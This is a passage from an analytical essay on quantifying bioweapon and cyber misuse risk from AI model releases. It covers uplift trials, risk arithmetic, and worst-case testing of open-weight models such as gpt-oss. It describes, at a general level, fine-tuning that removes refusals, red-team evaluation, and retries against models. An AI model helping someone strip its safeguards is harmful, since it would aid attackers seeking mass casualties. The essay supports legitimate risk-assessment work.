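"No significant effect" can describe a trial that found strong evidence against a large effect or one that was unlikely to detect any effect. The difference is the trial's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose that 5% of novices can do a task with web search and 25% can do it with a model, a fivefold improvement like the one in the running example. A researcher assigns ten people to a control group with web search and ten to a group with the model, then applies a standard one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least four people with the model must succeed for the result to be significant. If one person in the control group succeeds, at least six with the model must. Adding up the probabilities of all the significant outcomes gives the trial about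 a 14% chance of detecting the effect (its power). In about one trial in six, the group with the model would do no better than the control group. The researcher would need about 60 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

Reflection AI ran a trial of this size before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. An expert scored the plans and gave zero to nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The company acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

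That conclusion doesn't follow. The trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure help beyond the internet. Reflection AI's purpose was to compare Beam with another open model, which is a reasonable way to approach marginal risk but addresses a different question. Ten people are also too few. Even if all ten users of a model had failed, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. When nearly everybody scores zero, the most likely explanation is that the task was too hard for five hours, and a model could help a good deal without changing anyone's score.

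The Active Site trial, with about 75 people in each group, also had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It could still detect a much larger effect. If AI had made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have done so, and only four did. A fivefold effect is therefore very unlikely for novices doing those tasks with mid-2025 models, though a twofold effect remains quite possible.

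### From a task to a whole attack

Suppose an attack has five steps and fails if any of them fails. The chance of success is then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of getting through one step. In the running example the total without the release is 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to a chance of about 11.5% at each step if all five are equally hard. A model that doubles the chance at one step doubles the total, to 2 in 50,000. If it doubles the chance at all five, the total rises by 2⁵, or 32 times, to 32 in 50,000. The fivefold rise in the example needs only a 1.38-fold improvement at every step.

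Small effects deserve attention because they compound across tasks. Active Site's estimate for a typical task was 1.42, which compounds to 5.8 over five tasks (1.42⁵). The ends of its interval, 0.74 and 2.62, compound to 0.2 and 123, so the data are compatible with a model that greatly hinders attackers and with one that greatly helps them.

But there are good reasons not to compound the figure like this. Over three steps, 1.42 compounds to 2.9, above the upper limit of 2.62 that the trial found by directly measuring who completed all three core tasks. Participants also had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce a virus, so the results for the second task partly reflect the first, and multiplying them counts the same help twice.

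A more general difficulty is that the steps may not be independent. The formula is exact if each p is the chance of success among people who have already passed the earlier steps, but researchers usually have only averages over everyone they tested. Multiplying those averages is right only if people who pass one step are no more or less likely than others to pass the next. They are probably more likely to, so Righetti raised the later success rates in the epidemic model.

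Multiplying the average success rates for each step can greatly underestimate how often a mixed group of attackers succeeds. Suppose a tenth of them are skilled and have a 50% chance at each of the five steps, while the rest are novices with a 5% chance. The average at each step is 9.5%, and multiplying five of these gives about 1 in 130,000. The true average chance of completing all five steps is about 1 in 320, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled tenth.

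Multiplying the average chances of success at each step also misestimates a model's effect. If a model doubles every novice's chance at every step, the averages rise to 14% and their product rises sevenfold, but the true total rises by only 0.3%. A model that did nothing for novices but raised the skilled group's chance at each step from 50% to 60% would make the true total 2.5 times as high.

The figures are invented, but they bear on whom to test. The laboratory trials described here recruited novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR's author wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts, but admits that these are substantially harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research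 than for an established procedure.

### Two attempts at the conversion

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, use the chain of steps to estimate the expected number of casualties from a model's written instructions. They split these into steps and estimate each step's chance of being right from the 20 most similar entries in a reference set built from benchmark questions and other material. They multiply the chances to get the probability that someone who followed the instructions would succeed. Multiplying that probability by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent gives the score per attempt, which they multiply by a number of attempts per year to get an annual score.

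They tried this on a small open model that another developer had retrained to reduce its safeguards. For a nerve agent, the estimated chance of success was 0.82%. Past attacks averaged about 2,300 casualties, which gives about 19 expected casualties per attempt. They assumed 30 attempts a year, based on a count of American mass murders in 2017, which gives 568 expected casualties a year. For a bacterial agent, the estimated chance of success was 1.18%, with 0.58 expected casualties per attempt and 17.5 a year.

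No country has seen anything like 568 casualties a year from amateurs with nerve agents, so at least one of the inputs is badly wrong. One likely error is the number of attempts, which assumes that every mass murderer would try to make a chemical weapon. Kim and Potluri also assume that correct instructions are enough for success, which the laboratory trials give strong reason to doubt. When two people with PhD-level training rated the same instructions, they put the chance of success with the bacterial agent at 16.5%, 14 times the automated estimate. The method also never scores what a person could do without the model, so by itself it measures the threat but cannot show how much of it is uplift from the model.

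Kim and Potluri report that a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%. This holds when some steps are a little above the average and others a little below, so that the errors nearly cancel. If there are ten steps and every estimate is 10% too high, the final score is about 2.6 times what it should be. Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and suggest that the method is more dependable for comparing safety measures. That seems fair if the estimates for each step at least rank the models correctly.

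Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, used their threshold exceedance framework, a set of criteria for deciding whether a model gives "material uplift", to evaluate an unreleased model. Their 527 participants had some education in a relevant science but no expertise, except in the nuclear part, which required no background. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group had only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts who did not know who had used the model scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

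An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both the plans written from scratch and the revised ones. Only the radiological plans improved materially, and the biological plans improved the least. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

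Setting the criteria before seeing the results is better than letting a company decide afterwards what its results mean. But the criteria are designed to avoid false alarms. With 35 to 49 people in each group and several criteria that must all be met to raise an alarm, a model could give moderate help and still pass. The revised plans have a more basic problem, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. People usually improve their work when they return to it, so this design can't separate the model's contribution from the benefit of another four hours.

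Another criterion is whether the plans written with the model are reliable enough to work, and this is the closest the framework comes to producing a success rate. It compares the experts' estimates with the record of real plots. Of 89 known biological plots, 23 (26%) ended with someone using the agent, and the experts gave the model-assisted biological plans a 7% chance of getting that far. Only three of 42 radiological plots (7%) did, and the experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance. The threshold is therefore lowest for the kind of weapon that real attackers have had the least success with. The experts' estimates are also shaky, since technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6% and specialists in terrorist operations put it at about 20%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is a surprising choice for a safety test.

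Neither result gives a developer what the running example needs most, which is credible estimates of the chance of success with and without the model. MOCET estimates only the chance with the model. The threshold exceedance framework properly compares the two groups for new plans, but it reduces the comparison to whether the difference is material, and the underlying scores are opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

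### Volunteers, attackers and newer models

Volunteers in a trial have some advantages over attackers and some disadvantages. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain these without attracting attention, as an attacker would have to. But the trial ended after eight weeks, while an attacker can keep trying for years, practice getting better answers from a model, and recruit someone who already has the skills. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

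A control group without AI will also become harder to maintain. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search results, and four people in its internet group still reported using AI tools at times, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers will increasingly have to compare a new model with the best one already available. Detecting that smaller difference will take more participants.

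Results also go out of date quickly. By METR's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 was measured with mid-2025 models and people who had four hours of training in how to use them, so it may no longer hold for the models of late 2026.

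An author at METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check what the faster benchmarks mean, with companies relying on benchmarks in between. The proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, and the author says it doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back. A developer that intends to publish weights would have to run the trial first. Even then, it would learn what volunteers could do with the model over a few weeks, while attackers will have the weights, and whatever tools other people build around them, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

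## Testing an open-weight model as an attacker could modify it

A developer that tests only the version of a model it is about to publish may be testing a version no attacker will use, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals, add skills and connect the model to other tools. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compare the released version of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025, with versions that had further training. The released version scored zero on a set of long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the company's 20% estimate for human experts.

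The difference in dangerous capabilities between the safeguarded and modified versions of a model seems to grow with the model's size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found this pattern in two families of open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

An estimate for an open release therefore has to be based on the strongest version attackers could feasibly make. Suppose that in the running example the released model refuses every dangerous request, so a group that can't modify it still has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Ten of the 50 groups can modify it, which raises each one's chance to 21 in 50,000. The average over all 50 groups is then 5 in 50,000, as in the original example. A developer that tested only the released version would conclude that publishing it adds no risk. If one of the ten groups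 shares its modified copy, and the other 40 can use it equally well, the expected number of events rises from 0.005 to 0.021 a year.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing the model, OpenAI set out to answer two questions, which it lists in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

- Could attackers retrain gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
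- Would releasing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The first question is about the model's absolute capability, and the second is about how much risk it adds beyond existing open models.

Wallace and colleagues modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity.

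For comparison they used OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

| Biology test | Expert score | The retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a weapon | 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
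| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Below the consensus, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

On the multiple-choice test, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 in Wallace and colleagues' paper but lower than o3 in the model card. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card's results are for the released version, and a one-point difference in either direction means little. In four further tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

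The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level hacking contests, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of five exercises in simulated networks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

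An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated tries with the formula

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one try and α reflects how far the tries fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, the tries are independent. With invented figures of p = 5% and 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.4% if α is 1 but only 40% if α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, they estimated that it would take 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional contests. They point out that somebody searching public code for flaws could afford that many, while somebody trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

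OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company also answered no to the second question, because at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. SecureBio had compared the retrained model only with DeepSeek R1 and found the retrained model generally stronger. OpenAI's answer depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with the retrained model, came out while OpenAI was still testing.

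### How far the two answers hold

The second answer is more reliable because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models. The rivals' worst-case capabilities were therefore probably stronger than they looked, and the contribution of gpt-oss was probably smaller.

The first answer is harder to accept as it stands, because the true worst case could be higher than the one Wallace and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were basic, and that further training on a larger body of text might have added more.

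The threshold is also unclear. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was the test about errors in published procedures, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. It had also treated ChatGPT agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in that field. If o3 was below the threshold and ChatGPT agent was above it, the gap between them was probably not wide.

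The review was limited in other ways. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that the three reviewers made. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed and accidental help from legitimate companies, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

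In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for the machine learning conference ICLR, Wallace and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Their conclusion about harm may well be true, but they inferred it from test scores.

### Inkling and the open models of 2026

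Open models have improved greatly since that study. The table shows the scores in OpenAI's model card alongside those in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which covers an open-weight model the company released on July 15, 2026.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Best open model in Inkling's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 80.1% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
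| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 46.0% | 54.7% |

These are tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the two companies ran them under somewhat different conditions. But the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, are too large for the different conditions to explain. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below High, but we can't assume the same of these models. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

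In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab says it mainly considered the narrower question of whether releasing Inkling's weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open models. It adds that a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still be easier to misuse, so the company also considered how accessible and customizable Inkling was and that it accepts images and sound. Considering image input is sensible, because OpenAI had noted that its text-only gpt-oss was of limited use for laboratory work that depends on seeing things. A model with the same test scores that could examine a photograph of a failed experiment might help a novice more.

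The company first tested Inkling internally for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the ability to apply it, and a broad range of other harms. Four outside organizations then tested the model before release: FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity, Scale AI on general misuse, Handshake AI on conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research on deception and sabotage by the model itself. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to suppress refusals and used them to estimate the worst case. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

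The conclusion is plausible for a model that trailed several open rivals on general tests, but outsiders can check less than they could with gpt-oss. Only one of the four outside organizations worked on the kinds of attack that could cause a catastrophe. The model card gives no scores from the dangerous-capability tests and does not define "material". It does give a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its refusals. All nine models compared scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, and none of those scores applies to a copy with its refusals trained away.

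Two weeks later the company released a smaller model and reached the same conclusion about it. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), its compressed version runs on one high-end chip, while Inkling's needs at least four. The smaller model scored slightly higher than Inkling on GPQA Diamond, at 89.5%. The two would seem nearly equal if compared only on capability, but many more people can run the smaller one.

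### What a worst-case test can bound

A worst-case test estimates the greatest capability that someone can get out of a model with the testers' skill, money and data and the tools available at the time. If the testers did their work well, the result is an upper limit for an attacker who puts in less effort with the same tools. Someone who puts in more effort, or has better tools later, could get at least that much capability and possibly more.

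OpenAI has described its testing in terms of both a ceiling and a lower bound, and both descriptions can be right for different attackers. Wallace and colleagues wanted to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse", while the model card warns that the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

The date of a test matters more for open weights than for a hosted model because the developer can't withdraw the weights when tools improve. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from poor use of time and tools, which better software around the model might reduce. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems that divided a task among several AI agents performed better, but they did not try that approach.

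Even a perfect measurement of C would not give a probability. It could show that a modified model is worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, but turning that result into a probability of 5 in 50,000 would still require evidence from trials and judgment about whole attacks. The model's scores also wouldn't change if its easy availability encouraged another 50 groups to make an attempt.

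### The attacker's skill and budget

If a worst-case result is an upper bound only for some attackers, the developer has to say which ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five levels, with money running from under $1,000 to over $10 million, for example, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

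Most developers describe the attacker much more vaguely. Among the 12 developers whose safety policies Zhang surveyed, Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly published no such description. Zhang argues that two companies can appear to measure the same added risk while measuring it from different baselines.

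OpenAI's imaginary attacker has a budget in the millions of dollars, which falls in the taxonomy's second-highest level for money. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. OpenAI's attacker could spend at least 20 times that amount. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, so they also fall within the budget. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Attackers with that much money exceed the budget OpenAI assumed, and they may account for a large share of the risk of the very worst events.

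Extra skill and money also improved gpt-oss less than one might expect. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so an attacker with far less than OpenAI's budget could probably have achieved much of it. In cybersecurity, even OpenAI's engineers achieved almost no improvement. These results come from one model, and expensive training might improve another model more.

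One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalized microbiology graduate student who works alone for months with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Because the student already knows the basics, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using participants who also know the subject. The other example is a group of five criminals with moderate funds, good AI skills and about a week, who need a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. A company that called both "moderately capable" would probably run the wrong test for one of them.

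The levels can be hard to assign, even for Zhang, who devised them. Zhang describes the student as having little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which fits the lowest level of AI skill, but assigns the second level, which is for people who run their own models. The difference matters for an open-weight release because people at the lowest level can't use the download directly.

Attackers can also use modified models that they lack the skill to make. Changing a model's weights requires the fourth of the five skill levels, but someone at the second can run a copy that somebody else has changed. For open models, it would be safer to assume that every attacker who can run a model has the best modified version likely to be in circulation, and to use the profiles to determine what each could do with it.

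### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A developer can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering dangerous material out of the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing subject, which should take more data and skill than removing refusals. If filtering works, it reduces the most dangerous capability an attacker could get by modifying the model.

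The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained models on data with material related to biological threats removed. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtering also removed many harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, explores filtering individual tokens, which could in principle keep more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage.

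The resistance is impressive for an open model, but 300 million tokens is not much for a rich attacker. By a common rule of thumb, training a model like gpt-oss-120b on that much text would take at most a few dozen hours on one high-end chip, compared with the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train the original. An attacker with a budget in the millions would probably have more trouble finding enough specialist text. The result puts an upper limit on what a modest effort could achieve, but it leaves open what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could do.

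Filtering did much less for gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology. This may be because half of a large body of text still teaches most of the subject. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering method matter, but say that methods are hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much they removed.

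They think, based on the evidence so far, that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific domain, and works poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. They also leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Thinking Machines Lab also calls filtering an active research question.

An attacker who connects a filtered model to the web or to a collection of papers may also recover part of what the developer removed, since browsing was one of the main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to apply without already understanding the subject.

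Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is least promising in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful for breaking into a system would also remove much of what the model needs to find and repair security flaws.

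## Whether raising and lowering a small probability are symmetric

In the running example, the probability of an attack starts at 0.1% a year. Publishing the weights multiplies the odds by about five, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly probability. A safety measure that divides the odds by five from the same starting point would subtract only 0.08 percentage points, so it would do a fifth as much good as the release does harm.

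### Equal steps in odds, unequal steps in probability

Bayes' rule describes how a new observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Bayes' rule* states the formula for any two rival hypotheses, so we can also use the odds to compare a high yearly risk with a low one, for example.

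Raising and lowering a probability are exactly symmetric when measured in log-odds. Multiplying any odds by 10 and then dividing by 10 returns the original odds. In base 10, the tenfold rise adds one to the log-odds and the tenfold fall subtracts one. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, describes how the physicist E. T. Jaynes measured evidence in decibels, like sound. A likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 2 is about 3, and the strength of the evidence is the same however confident someone was beforehand.

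Converting the odds back to probabilities breaks the symmetry everywhere except at 50%.

| Starting probability | Odds × 10 | Odds ÷ 10 | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.89 points | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 40.9 points | 40.9 points |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.01% | 0.09 points | 0.89 points |

A probability of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but can rise by much more. For a rare event with probability p, multiplying the odds by k raises the probability by about (k − 1)p, and dividing them by k lowers it by about (1 − 1/k)p, so the rise is about k times the fall.

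In an example on Arbital's page, about 1 in 100,000 blood donors has HIV. A test correctly identifies 99.7% of infected people and 99.8% of uninfected people. A positive result is about 500 times more probable for an infected donor, so it raises the probability of infection from 0.001% to about 0.5%. A negative result is about 330 times more probable for an uninfected donor, so it lowers the probability from 0.001% to about 0.000003%. The two results are almost equally strong evidence, but the positive result changes the probability by about 500 times as much.

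### Why expected harm follows the probability

The expected harm from an attack is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, raising its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.99% adds $8.9 billion to the expected yearly loss, while lowering it to 0.01% reduces that loss by $0.9 billion.

Arbital recommends log-odds partly because they match intuition. It says the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million "feels like a ..." than the difference between 11% and a hair over 10%. The first difference is nearly 90 times as big on the log-odds scale, which is a good measure of how much evidence it would take to move someone from one belief to the other. But both differences are almost exactly one percentage point, so for an attack that would cost $1 trillion, each changes the expected cost by about $10 billion a year. A reader of the page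 similarly objected that a tenfold rise from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ matters much less than a tenfold rise from 1%.

In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI raises the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the average epidemic is equally deadly in both cases, that implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A measure that instead cut the 0.15% probability by the same factor would prevent about 1,800 expected deaths a year.

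The asymmetry also matters when nobody knows whether a release will raise or lower the risk. Suppose the base rate of an attack is 0.1%, and a developer thinks a release is equally likely to multiply the odds by 10, by helping attackers, or divide them by 10, by helping defenders. The two effects cancel out in log-odds, but the average probability is (0.99% + 0.01%) / 2, or 0.5%, which is five times the base rate. Uncertainty about the direction of the effect is therefore a poor reason to treat a release as neutral. The release raises the expected risk unless the developer thinks the protective effect is at least about ten times as likely as the harmful one.

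Extinction is a partial exception. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, compares halving a probability of 50% with halving one of 1%. If survival is worth a fixed amount, the first halving is worth 50 times as much as the second. But if p is a yearly risk of extinction, halving it permanently raises the expected length of the future from 1/p years to 2/p, a gain of two years when p is 50% and 100 years when it is 1%. Howes was unsure about this model too, and suggested that it may be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate. An attack that does $1 trillion of damage and leaves most people alive doesn't raise this difficulty, because its expected yearly cost is proportional to its probability.

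Log-odds are still convenient for building an estimate. Howes shows that when an event requires several steps and is unlikely overall, its log-odds are approximately the sum of the logarithms of the chances at each step. In the five-step attack described earlier, a 1.38-fold improvement at each step adds 0.14 per step, or 0.70 in total, which is a fivefold increase. Two analysts whose base rates differ by a factor of a hundred can agree on that 0.70, but their estimates of the resulting harm will still differ by a factor of a hundred.

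### Learning about a release and making one

Bayes' rule governs belief after an observation. A release changes the attackers' chances themselves, whether or not anyone is watching.

The forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues illustrate the difference between lowering an estimate of a risk and lowering the risk itself. The panel's median forecast of a major outbreak fell after the laboratory trial found no measurable benefit from AI, but the risk had not changed.

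Statisticians write the probability of Y after observing X as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y after someone brings X about as P(Y | do(X)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates the difference with Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas don't cause migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she doesn't, because she is more likely to be deficient on the days she eats one. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, the probability is 26% either way, because her choice is no longer evidence of a deficiency.

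Releases have the same problem, because developers don't choose at random which models to publish. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous and half are mild, and developers mostly publish the mild ones.

| | Share that developers publish | Yearly risk if withheld | Yearly risk if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 10% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Mild models | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this example, publishing never lowers a model's risk. The average risk would be 0.30% if developers published every model and 0.20% if they withheld them all. But the published models average only 0.14% because nine-tenths of them are mild, while the withheld models average 0.28% because nine-tenths of them are dangerous. Comparing the two groups would therefore make publishing appear to halve the risk.

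An analyst can correct the comparison by comparing dangerous models only with dangerous ones and mild models only with mild ones. The general condition for this correction is the back-door criterion, which roughly requires adjusting for whatever influences both the decision and the outcome, without adjusting for anything the decision itself changes. Analysts cannot do this for catastrophic attacks from the historical record, because it contains few releases to compare and almost no attacks.

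Asking forecasters doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, makes this point about betting markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People betting on the chance of nuclear war if an American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and the possibility that a president who declared one might be inclined to do other dangerous things. Likewise, the low forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a world with closed weights and other safeguards may partly reflect the kind of world they imagined, since governments that required such safeguards would probably be more careful about biological risks in other ways. A question meant to measure a policy's effect should ask forecasters to hold those other differences fixed.

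Unlike an outsider, a developer already knows its model's test results and its own reasons for releasing or withholding the model, so it learns nothing new about the model from its decision. But it still needs to estimate what the release will cause.

Risk modelers therefore need tools for both jobs. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event affects the probability of another. Modelers can use Bayesian updating to refine the network's estimates as benchmark results and incidents come in, and Judea Pearl's "do-calculus" to predict the effect of a deliberate intervention. Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them.

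The factor of five in the running example is an odds ratio between two possible worlds, and it can't be calculated from a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concludes that mapping a model's capabilities directly to risk isn't feasible because the links between them are too complex. It relies instead on experts to estimate the effect at different levels of capability. A controlled trial supports part of the estimate well, because it randomly assigns access to a model and can therefore measure the effect of that access. But it measures the effect in a laboratory, and the developer wants to know the effect on attacks.

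Forecasters don't expect the probability of an outbreak to rise in proportion to novices' success. When Parry and colleagues' panel imagined a fivefold gain in novices' success, its outbreak forecast rose only about 2.3-fold. For a tenfold gain, with 50% of novices succeeding, the forecast was 1.3%, about 4.3 times the original. It makes sense for the forecast to rise somewhat less than novices' success, because it includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which help for novices would hardly affect.

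### The floor under withholding

Releasing and withholding a model are two sides of one comparison. In the running example, the gap is 0.4 points in either direction. Describing the release as a 400% increase and withholding as an 80% reduction makes them sound different, but only because the percentages use different starting points. (The developer's inability to take back published weights is a real difference between the two choices, but it comes from the nature of downloads and has nothing to do with the arithmetic.)

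The asymmetry appears when we compare two different actions from the same starting point. Suppose a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material would divide the odds of an attack by five, while releasing the capability would multiply them by five.

| | Weights withheld | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| No screening law | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Screening law | 0.02% | 0.1% |

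With the law in place, releasing the weights still multiplies the risk by five, from 0.02% to 0.1%. A developer might argue that the law makes up for the release because the two together leave the risk at 0.1%, but this ignores the lower risk the law would bring if the weights were withheld. The effect of each action in percentage points also depends on the other. The law lowers the risk by 0.08 points if the developer withholds the weights and by 0.4 if it publishes them, while the release raises the risk by 0.4 points without the law and by 0.08 with it. All this assumes that both factors of five stay the same when the base rate changes, which needs separate evidence.

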